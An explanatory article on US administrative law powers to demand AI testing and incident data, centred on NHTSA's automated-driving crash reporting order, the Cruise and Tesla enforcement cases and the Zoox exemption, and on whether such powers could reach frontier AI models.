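# How US sector regulators can demand AI testing data, and whether their powers reach frontier models

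## What gives an agency the power to demand data about an AI system

Several US agencies can require companies to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or to report how those systems perform, because the AI is part of something the agency already regulates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees car safety, collects reports of crashes involving automated driving. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence about medical devices that contain machine learning before their makers may sell them. Bank supervisors inspect the models banks use to approve loans and detect fraud. These agencies are sectoral regulators, meaning that each has legal authority over one industry or class of product.

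The most capable AI models do not fit this arrangement well. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and draft a bank's letters, and the gravest harms people fear from it, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, do not belong to any single industry. Whether an existing power could apply to such a model depends first on general rules of administrative law, which governs what agencies may do.

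Federal agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided", the Supreme Court wrote in 2022 (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*, 2025). A statute that gives an agency a power also names the companies, products or activities it covers, such as motor vehicles, medical devices or banks. Without such a covered party or product, the agency cannot demand data, however serious the risk or useful the information. The President cannot fill a gap by moving powers between departments. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch generally treats as binding, has concluded that only an act of Congress can shift a bureau's statutory duties from one Cabinet department to another.

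### Four ways of getting data

When a product needs approval before sale, the company has to give the agency enough evidence or stay off the market. *Powers of Agencies* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) gives the example of nuclear power, where no utility can start up a plant until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it. The FDA's premarket review of certain medical devices follows the same principle.

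An order to report requires a company to file the information an agency wants in writing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, can order a corporation to file special reports and answer specific questions in writing. NHTSA uses a continuing order of this kind to require named companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation.

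In an examination, agency staff go through a company's books and systems and question its employees. A bank examiner might ask for the records of how the bank tested its credit-scoring model, and would keep the findings confidential.

An investigative demand, or administrative subpoena, compels a company to produce documents or testimony, according to the definition in the Congressional Research Service's 2006 legal analysis, *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations*. Statutes use different names for these demands, but a U.S. Department of Justice report on them counted them all as administrative subpoenas. Officials who suspect a defect in a driver-assistance system might use one to get the manufacturer's engineering records.

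For AI, it matters a lot whether an agency can make a company create new information. A subpoena mostly reaches existing records, so a subpoena for test results will produce nothing if the developer never ran the test. An order to report can make a company compile figures and explain them. The power to approve a product before sale gives an agency more leverage, because a company that wants approval will run whatever tests the agency expects. Where its statute allows, an agency can also write a rule that requires tests.

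### Statute, rule, order and guidance

The consequences of refusing a request for data depend on the request's legal form. A statute is an act of Congress. A rule is a regulation that an agency writes under a statute, and it has the force of law for everyone it covers. LSU Law's *The Delegation Problem* recounts courts' worry that agencies could make such law behind closed doors. Congress responded in part with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to give public notice, usually with a chance to comment. An agency can usually issue an order faster than a rule, but an order binds only the companies that receive it.

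Guidance is an agency's published view of good practice or of what the law means. Unlike a statute or rule, it is not binding, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Ignoring it can still be risky, because the officials who wrote the guidance often also decide which firms to investigate and which products to approve.

Congress sets the penalty for defying a binding demand. In 1950, the penalty for failing to file a report with the FTC was $100 a day, starting once the failure had lasted thirty days after notice, and the government had to sue to collect it. To enforce a subpoena, an agency ordinarily has to ask a federal judge to order compliance. A company that disobeys the judge risks punishment for contempt of court.

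Unlike an agency's order to a company, a presidential executive order directs the executive branch. It cannot create power over private firms without a basis in the Constitution or a statute. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), for example, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which AI developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, the section on this framework cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

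A practice can exist before a law formalizes it, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Companies sometimes comply with requests they could lawfully refuse, but an agency that relies on this has little leverage if one refuses.

### The test courts apply

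When a company fights a demand for information, courts start from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing and marketing practices, and a court of appeals had backed the order. The companies filed compliance reports. About four years later, the FTC had no evidence of a new violation but ordered them to report again within thirty days, with a complete statement of their prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Morton Salt and International Salt declined to supply the details, arguing that the FTC had no power to ask and was on a "fishing expedition".

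The Court assumed for argument's sake that the FTC was fishing, and ruled for the government anyway. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency's power of inquiry to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion, or simply because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. A demand is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- the inquiry is within the agency's authority;
- the demand is not too indefinite;
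- the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The Congressional Research Service's 2006 analysis of subpoenas gives a four-part version. The subpoena must meet the terms of the statute that authorizes it and seek relevant documents, the government must not already have the information, and enforcement must not abuse the court's process. Neither version requires the agency to show that the company probably did something wrong.

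For AI, the most important condition is authority. If NHTSA asked a carmaker for the track-test results of its automatic steering, the carmaker could object to little except the cost of complying and the wording of the request, because the product is a motor vehicle and the request is specific and clearly relevant. An equally specific request to a chatbot developer for its tests on biological weapons would still fail, because it doesn't concern motor vehicles.

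The salt companies also objected that the FTC had never used its reporting power in this way. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that an agency does not lose a power by not using it, although long disuse may be a reason to examine closely whether the power exists. The Court also accepted that the word "reports" has limits. One of the companies had warned that the FTC might next require carmakers to file automobiles as part of their reports, and Jackson replied that the power would stop well short of that. He declined to define the limit in the abstract. An agency that used a reporting power to make a developer run expensive new tests would probably be closer to that limit than one that asked for results already on file.

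The two companies also weakened their case by never asking the FTC to narrow its order. Courts expect a company to try that first, which is one reason so many disputes over information end in negotiation, without a ruling.

### Repeated collections and trade secrets

An agency with clear authority still has to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. Before putting the same questions to ten or more people or companies within a year, it must publish its plan, take comments and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office. The public normally has 60 days to comment, then another 30 when the plan goes to OMB. Approval comes with a control number and lasts at most three years, so an agency that wants ongoing reports must renew it regularly. If a request doesn't show a currently valid number, nobody can be penalized for ignoring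 it. Government forms carry a notice saying so, including the form at the front of the Congressional Research Service's 2006 subpoena analysis.

The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts an investigation of specific companies, but not a general inquiry into a whole industry. The Act applies to collections from ten or more respondents, and OMB's regulations presume that a collection addressed to all or most of an industry meets that threshold. A general inquiry into frontier AI would therefore usually be covered, even though the industry has few developers.

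A company can seldom refuse to hand over test results solely because they would reveal trade secrets, though companies often raise this objection. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court denied that corporations have an unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret. The law mostly protects companies' secrets after the agency has received them. The Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, that exemption has covered at least the commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such material without legal authorization, punishable by dismissal and up to a year in prison.

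These laws restrain officials but don't protect the data from theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Confidentiality also has a drawback for the public, since an agency may hold years of test results that no outside researcher can check.

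### Three kinds of record

People often use "safety data" to mean three different kinds of material. Testing data are the results of tests on an AI system, such as how often a car's software brakes in time for a dummy pedestrian. Incident reports record what went wrong in use, such as a crash, an injury or a break-in. Internal process documents describe how a company works, such as who must approve an update before it reaches customers.

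Incident reports, test results and written procedures cannot replace one another. A hundred crash reports reveal little about a system's safety without the number of miles it drove, and they arrive after the harm. Test results come earlier, but they hold only for the conditions of the test. A developer can have a well-written procedure and still get terrible results. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, treats several of these kinds of information separately. It requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and it sets up a separate mechanism for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

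### General-purpose and frontier models

Federal law defines artificial intelligence broadly, as any machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*). Since Executive Order 14434 was signed at the end of September 2026, some federal documents have used "Super Intelligence" where statutes use "artificial intelligence", but the order kept the statutory definition (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

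A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, so the definition is hard to use in a law that must identify in advance who has to comply. SB 53 instead sets a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The state's legislature acknowledged a weakness of any such threshold in its findings, reprinted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. Executive Order 14409 instead uses a model's ability in cyber operations as the criterion, with a classified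 benchmark and a decision by the director of the National Security Agency.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers might have the model try to break into a simulated company network, or have biologists judge whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen. Sectoral regulators are used to tests of whether a product does its job safely. A model can pass all of those tests as a medical or banking tool and still be able to plan a cyberattack.

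By early December 2026, Congress had not made frontier models a covered product. Hashim and colleagues report that three bills then pending would create a new regulator for them in the Commerce Department. Until one passes, any binding federal demand for evaluation results must rest on a statute written for something else. Six questions show how far such a statute reaches, and the salt case provides an answer to each.

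| Question | The FTC's 1947 order to the salt producers |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Corporations engaged in commerce; here, those already under the earlier order |
| What triggers the duty? | The FTC's own decision to order a report, with no evidence of a violation |
| What must the company hand over? | A detailed account of its compliance, with prices and terms of sale |
| When? | Within thirty days |
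| Under what penalty? | $100 a day after notice and a further thirty days, through a civil suit |
| Who sees it? | The FTC, which may use it for any of its duties |

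## NHTSA's standing order on crashes involving automated driving

NHTSA's standing general order on automated driving works much like the FTC's order to the salt producers. It names the companies that must report, and NHTSA needed no evidence that any of them had broken the law. Unlike the salt producers, who had to file only one report, these companies must file a new one whenever they learn of a crash that meets the order's criteria.

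The order applies to crashes involving either of two kinds of technology. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, controls both steering and speed, but the human driver must stay engaged. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. The levels come from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which classes an ADS as Level 3, 4 or 5.

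Until 2021, NHTSA often learned about crashes involving driving automation late or not at all. Its older "early warning" rules require only quarterly reports, and a manufacturer can leave out a death unless someone has alleged a defect. Those reports also don't identify which cars had driving automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. On June 29, 2021, the agency served the first version of the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

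### Who has to report

NHTSA issued the order under 49 U.S.C. 30166(g)(1)(A), a clause of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The clause lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", but only to carry out the Act, which deals with motor vehicles and their equipment.

NHTSA brings driving software under the Act by classifying it as "motor vehicle equipment". The order defines that term to cover any Level 2 system or ADS on a vehicle, including its software and other components, even at the prototype stage. A company that only writes code can therefore count as a manufacturer. NHTSA also ties its questions to manufacturers' existing duty under the Act to keep their products free of defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, and to recall any products that have them. Crash reports bear directly on that duty, so a company would struggle to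 argue under the *Morton Salt* test that they are irrelevant.

A company must report crashes only after NHTSA serves it with the order, even if it is already testing prototypes on public roads. The service list had 106 names in 2026, including Ford, Tesla, Waymo, the chip designers Nvidia and Qualcomm, and the bus operator Transdev. NHTSA expects to add about four companies a year and drop some that close or merge, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Car owners, individual drivers and independent dealers do not have to report.

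### Which crashes count

A crash falls under the order only if it happens on a publicly accessible road in the United States and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A driver's attempt to switch the system on during that window counts as engagement, even if the system didn't turn on. A car can be involved in a crash without hitting anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a fence.

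Because of the 30-second window, a crash must still be reported if the system hands control back to the driver just before impact. NHTSA defends 30 seconds as long enough to cover the handoff between computer and human, and any confusion drivers have about whether they or the computer is driving.

A company must report the most serious crashes within five calendar days of learning of them. These are crashes in which someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user", or an air bag opens in any vehicle involved. If the car has an ADS, the deadline also applies when any vehicle involved is towed away.

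A company must report less serious crashes only if the car has an ADS. The report is due by the 15th of the following month if the company expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. It must also report crashes that do less damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the company doesn't have to report it.

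Five examples show how these criteria work together. In the first four, the system was engaged at the moment of impact.

| Crash | Report due | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car, tow-away only | None | A tow-away counts only for an ADS car |
| ADS car, tow-away only | Within five days | A tow-away is enough for an ADS car |
| ADS car, $1,500 of damage and nothing worse | By the 15th of the next month | The damage exceeds $1,000 |
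| Level 2 car, air bag opens in the other vehicle | Within five days | An air bag in any vehicle involved counts |
| ADS car, system switched off 40 seconds before impact | None | The system was off throughout the 30-second window |

The order would not cover the last crash, even if it killed someone. But if the driver had tried to switch the system back on ten seconds before impact, the company would have to report the death.

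### What a report contains

The company fills in an online form with facts about the vehicle, the road, the damage and the worst injury anyone has alleged, and describes what happened in a free-text narrative. It must file even if it has not verified the facts or disagrees with them, but can leave gaps where it has no information. If it later learns something materially new about any of nine listed items, such as the severity of an injury or whether the system was engaged, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month.

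The order requires companies to report incidents, but not to run tests or hand over test results. A developer that had never tested its emergency braking would comply if it reported its crashes on time. The order covers prototypes, so NHTSA learns about some crashes during road trials, but companies do not have to report failures on a private track or in a simulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency has had a separate, voluntary program, AV TEST, for information about testing.

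In 2026, some commenters on the order asked NHTSA to add independent checks, including third-party verification built into the vehicles. NHTSA replied that such design requirements fall outside an incident-reporting program. It added that it doesn't rely on self-reporting alone, because it can compare the filings with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints. A worrying report can also lead to a defect investigation, in which NHTSA can demand much more information.

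### Three fields a company can keep secret

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, usually every month. A company can claim confidentiality for only three parts of the form: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system is meant to handle), and the narrative.

For everything else, the order expressly gives no assurance of privacy, because such an assurance would strengthen a company's claim to the *Argus Leader* exemption. NHTSA adds that police records already make facts of this kind widely available.

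To claim confidentiality for one of the three fields, a company checks a box and sends NHTSA's chief counsel a letter justifying the claim. In the narrative, it must bracket the specific words it wants to protect. NHTSA keeps the bracketed text out of the public file until the chief counsel rules, so even a weak claim can keep the public from reading an account of a crash for some time.

Consumer Reports (2026) supported renewing the collection but objected to this arrangement. It accepted that some technical details deserve protection, but argued that what happened in a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be confidential. NHTSA answered that it is bound by federal law on business secrets and would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims to see whether it could release more. That answer leaves open why a whole narrative should ever qualify as confidential. The order already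 instructs companies to keep their claims narrow, and NHTSA could enforce that instruction more strictly without any change in law.

### What a late report can cost

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of as much as $27,874 a day for each violation. The penalties for one related series of violations cannot total more than $139,356,994. NHTSA can also refer the company to the Justice Department, which can sue to compel an answer.

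Suppose a company files ten reports, each 20 days late. If each late report counts as a separate violation, the maximum penalty is 200 violation-days × $27,874 = $5,574,800. The company would reach the overall cap at about 5,000 violation-days, for example with 100 reports each 50 days late.

NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours of staff time, shared among engineers, managers and a lawyer, and costs about $253. The maximum penalty for one day is about 110 times that, so a company that withholds a report is probably not doing so to save the cost of preparing it.

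### How the order changed from 2021 to 2025

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required companies to report a serious crash within one day, whether the car had an ADS or a Level 2 system, and to update the report within ten days. They also had to report all other ADS crashes monthly. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued that August, made no substantive change.

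The next revision, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), began to relax the reporting deadlines. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) reports that the revision created a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and changed the definition of "engaged", partly in response to industry concerns. The 2025 version went further by removing some crashes from the order.

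| Version in force from | Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Air bag only | Level 2 tow-away only | Minor ADS crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | One day | One day | One day | Monthly |
| May 2023 | One day | Five days | Five days | Monthly |
| June 2025 | Five days | Five days | No report | Monthly, with a damage threshold |

The 2025 amendment also narrowed the criterion for vulnerable road users, which now requires that a vehicle strike the person rather than that the crash merely involve them. Companies no longer have to file a monthly statement that they have nothing to report. When two companies know the same facts about a crash, only one of them has to report it.

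NHTSA said it ended the one-day reports because they forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to call the agency right away about the most notable crashes. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused investigators, who could not always tell that two filings described the same crash. NHTSA expects the total burden on industry to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

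Those are good reasons for a longer deadline, but NHTSA gave a different reason for no longer collecting reports of Level 2 tow-aways. It said it had kept the kinds of reports that had most informed its investigations. The change will probably still lose some useful information. A crash that leaves a car undrivable can reveal a steering or braking fault even if no one is hurt, and NHTSA would want to find that fault before it injures someone. The agency can still learn of such crashes from owners' complaints and the news, and manufacturers must still report any safety defect they identify.

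### What counts as knowing about a crash

The five-day deadline runs from the day a company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a lawsuit, a news story or data sent by the car. But the order does not require a company to look for crashes.

Consumer Reports called this a significant weakness and cited two fatal crashes of Fords with BlueCruise, described in a March 2026 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. Ford was already collecting data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but it had not designed those programs to transmit crash data or to meet the order's requirements. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash. It learned of the other crash, in Philadelphia, a month after it happened, when the Board's investigators contacted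 the company.

Consumer Reports proposed requiring manufacturers to identify and report crashes if they have the technical ability to receive data from their cars or monitor their performance. NHTSA kept the existing definition, pointing out that it covers information from any source and in any form. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the duty still begins only when information arrives. A company that builds a better detection system therefore has to report more, and its record looks worse than that of a rival without one.

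### When the order expires

The order lasts three years from the date it was issued. NHTSA's chief counsel signed it on April 24, 2025, so it will expire on April 24, 2028, unless NHTSA amends or withdraws it first.

Some law-firm notes give an expiration date two years earlier. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, for example, gives April 2026. That is three years after the Second Amended order of April 5, 2023, which the 2025 order replaced, so the date no longer applies. NHTSA can still penalize violations of earlier versions, because the 2025 order expressly keeps those versions enforceable.

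The order also depends on OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which has its own time limit. OMB last approved the collection on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA began the renewal on March 4, 2026, when it described the approval as current and asked to extend it. In its second notice, on May 26, it asked instead for a three-year "reinstatement", the usual term when an approval has lapsed.

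If the order's control number lapsed, the order would remain in force, but a company accused of missing a deadline during the lapse could raise it as a defense. Relying on that defense to stop reporting would be risky, since the lapse would not excuse lies in reports that the company did file.

The first notice drew fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported the renewal. AAMVA, which represents US state and Canadian provincial motor vehicle administrators, called the order the only existing mechanism that gives NHTSA timely, mandatory incident data on these systems. One commenter wanted Level 2 systems dropped from the order, but NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations. It left the order unchanged.

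NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation. It would then no longer have to serve the order on each company separately or reissue it every three years. Honigman reported that NHTSA planned to publish a proposal in November 2025. The law firm Sidley expected the proposal to largely codify the order and possibly widen what companies must report. In late May 2026, NHTSA still described the rulemaking as planned and discussed only what would happen "if" it published a proposal. It said it would reconsider the 30-second window as part of the rulemaking.

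### What the crash data show

NHTSA's first public release, in June 2022, covered about ten months, in which companies reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems and 130 involving an ADS. The numbers have since grown. For each year of the renewed collection, NHTSA expects 9,574 filings, made up of 3,704 initial reports on Level 2 crashes, 5,425 on ADS crashes, and 445 updates. These are forecasts, and some crashes will produce more than one report. But after several months under the new criteria, NHTSA found the Level 2 figure consistent with the reports it was receiving.

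The increase does not show that the systems have become more dangerous, because many more cars have them and robotaxis drive far more miles than they did in 2022. The order does not require companies to report mileage or the number of vehicles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. If one company has 100 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 20 crashes in one million, the second company's crash rate is twice as high, but it would look safer in NHTSA's data because it reported fewer crashes.

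Several commenters asked for more data, including mileage. NHTSA declined because the order is an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, and adding mileage would change its focus and increase the burden on companies. NHTSA can still request mileage later, in an investigation. This is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but without mileage the public can't tell from the data whether these cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

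Comparing manufacturers is also hard because some detect their crashes much better than others. Robotaxis carry many sensors and usually belong to a fleet that the company monitors. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner calls. NHTSA warns that a company with better data collection could have more reports because it knows about more crashes. Tesla, whose cars can send crash data automatically, accounted for 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes in the 2022 release. That share reflects how well Tesla detected crashes and how many of its cars were using the system, as well as how safely they drove.

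Individual records also have problems. Companies sometimes classified a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. Initial reports are often incomplete, and many narratives are missing from the public file. Tesla routinely claimed that its narratives were confidential, including those for early crashes of the robotaxi service it launched in Austin in June 2025, so a reader could see that a Tesla robotaxi had hit something but not the company's account of how it happened. Waymo generally left its narratives public.

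### Cruise's incomplete reports

The best-known enforcement case under the order concerns Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash promptly, but its first reports left out that its car had dragged the woman. That was the most important fact for an agency looking for defects, because a human driver's mistake led to the initial collision, but the automated system itself moved the car and dragged her after failing to recognize where she was.

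In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. At the maximum daily rate in the 2025 order, a single violation would reach that amount in about 54 days. Two months later, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors brought the case under the general law against falsifying records, which applies to reports to any federal agency.

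The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to disclose how many vehicles it operated, how many miles they drove and whether they had a driver. NHTSA declines to collect these figures across the industry, but it obtained them from Cruise after a violation. They were of limited use because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Cruise does not appear on the 2025 service list.

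### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order. The agency had found that Tesla filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The version of the order then in force required companies to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla had submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others over time. It attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

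NHTSA set out to examine the cause and extent of the delays, whether any reports were still missing, and whether the ones it had received were complete. A single report filed 120 days late could carry a penalty of up to $3,344,880 at the 2025 rate.

How much Tesla could owe depends heavily on when it had notice. If a car transmitted evidence of a crash but a software fault kept it from the employees who file reports, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice from the day the evidence arrived. Tesla could answer that nobody there knew. The order's definition of notice favors NHTSA because it covers information a company has received from any internal or external source, in any form. Ford could make a stronger argument about its BlueCruise crashes because its cars were never set up to send the crash data.

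## NHTSA's defect investigations, exemptions and planned driving tests

NHTSA learns from a crash report that a driving system was involved in a collision, but often not why the collision happened. Evidence that might explain the cause, such as test results and design documents, stays with the manufacturer because no US agency approves driving software before sale. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, NHTSA's rules on features such as brakes, lamps and mirrors. In the European Union, by contrast, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle, including any automated driving system, before the maker can sell it.

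The US standards also barely cover driving itself. The brake standard limits a car's stopping distance once the brakes are applied, but no standard tests whether an ADS will detect a stopped school bus and brake for it. NHTSA gets closer to evidence of how an ADS drives when it investigates a suspected defect or when a company needs an exemption from the standards.

### From crash reports to a recall

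A defect investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks into a pattern of complaints or crashes. It typically sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter with numbered questions and a deadline. If it is still concerned after reading the answers, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it examines the design more closely and can send another letter. NHTSA can then close the case or press for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall.

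Just Auto describes the engineering analysis as a required step before NHTSA can pursue a recall. A manufacturer can still recall its cars at any stage.

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a Level 2 system despite its name. The agency suspects that glare, fog or dust can obscure the cameras' view without the software detecting the problem and warning the driver in time. Crash reports filed under the standing order prompted a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars in October 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

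In May 2025, NHTSA used the open case to ask Tesla about the driverless robotaxi service it planned to launch in Austin. Smart Cities Dive reported that the nine-page letter asked how Tesla planned to evaluate its technology for the service. Tesla had to answer, but it did not need NHTSA's approval to start the service, which it launched the next month.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. By then, the case covered about 3.2 million cars. The agency had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the suspected defect and was looking at six more.

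### What NHTSA asked Tesla for in July 2026

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, many with several parts, and gave it until August 12 to answer. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers far more than a company must include in a crash report.

| Kind of evidence | Examples of what NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Mileage | Miles driven each month since July 2024, by driving mode and car model |
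| Versions | The FSD release and firmware in each crashed car; all relevant changes to the system, including any planned for the next 120 days |
| Logs | Vehicle data, video and the system's planned path for each crash; the time between the last visibility warning and the crash |
| Validation results | Every test, simulation or study of the suspected defect, whether finished or planned; how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
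| Training data | The size of the datasets, how many examples show fog, glare or dust, and a random sample |
| Design reasoning | Why Tesla changed a visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime |

NHTSA also asked for the emails, meeting notes and test records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It knew about the document because Tesla had handed it over earlier in the same investigation. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as aimed at that decision.

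Some of the most useful numbers NHTSA requested in the letter are error counts for two features that detect poor visibility. It asked how often the software was right, how often it missed poor visibility, and how often it raised a false alarm. Suppose the software flags 900 of 1,000 foggy scenes and wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 clear ones. It misses 10% of the foggy scenes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the clear ones. If engineers raise the threshold to prevent needless braking, false alarms might fall to 50 while missed foggy scenes rise from 100 to 250, or 25%. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any such tradeoffs, which crash reports could never show, in updates released since April 2023.

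The letter did not order Tesla to run new tests. If Tesla had no measurements of camera performance in fog, for instance, NHTSA asked for comparable data or, if there was none, a reasoned description of how performance would differ from clear conditions. The letter did require some new analysis, including an assessment for each crash of whether a later update to Tesla's image processing would have helped.

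Refusing to answer, or answering late or incompletely, carries the same maximum penalties as breaking the standing order. Tesla could withhold legally privileged documents if it listed them and explained why. To protect trade secrets, it could file a confidential version for NHTSA and a redacted one for the public.

On August 5, a week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA agreed the next day, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight included the crash logs, the full set of tests and the "Radar Saves Us" records, which meant that much of the best evidence was not due until September 23, more than 23 months after the investigation began. The dataset sizes and error counts were still due in August.

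NHTSA also asks for test results in preliminary investigations. In December 2025, it was investigating reports that Tesla's FSD had run red lights and entered opposing lanes, based on 62 complaints, 14 reports under the standing order and four news stories. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) made 11 requests, including one for every relevant test and simulation and one for an explanation of how Tesla decides that a feature is mature enough to lose its "beta" label. Tesla had until January 19, 2026, to respond, and NHTSA (2026) later gave it until February 23 to supply mileage and other usage data.

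Even a broad letter covers only what the investigators choose to ask. According to Senator Markey's office, lawmakers wanted to know whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's public claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving, or requested the data behind them. In its July letter, NHTSA quoted 15 public statements about FSD by Tesla and Elon Musk and asked whether each was accurate, but it did not ask how Tesla had calculated its safety statistics.

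### Exemptions as a bargain

A manufacturer that wants an exemption from safety standards needs NHTSA's approval, so the agency can see evidence earlier than it would in an investigation, which starts after something has gone wrong or looks suspicious. Under 49 U.S.C. 30113, NHTSA can let the manufacturer sell or deploy a limited number of vehicles that do not meet all the standards, on terms the agency considers appropriate.

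Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied for an exemption in August 2025. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or brake pedal, and passengers sit in two facing rows. The vehicle did not meet parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, windshield wipers and rear visibility. Zoox had to show that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant one, and that an exemption would serve the public interest. It submitted nine appendices with its application, and NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle's design, the ADS and how Zoox would operate it, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The public could read redacted versions and comment for 30 days.

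NHTSA granted the exemption at the end of July 2026. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and Zoox may charge fares if state and local authorities agree. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists what Zoox accepted in return:

- It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report each month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements of the ADS.
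- After an incident, it must supply crash data, video and police reports within set deadlines.
- It must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, and must not operate in adverse weather.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk.

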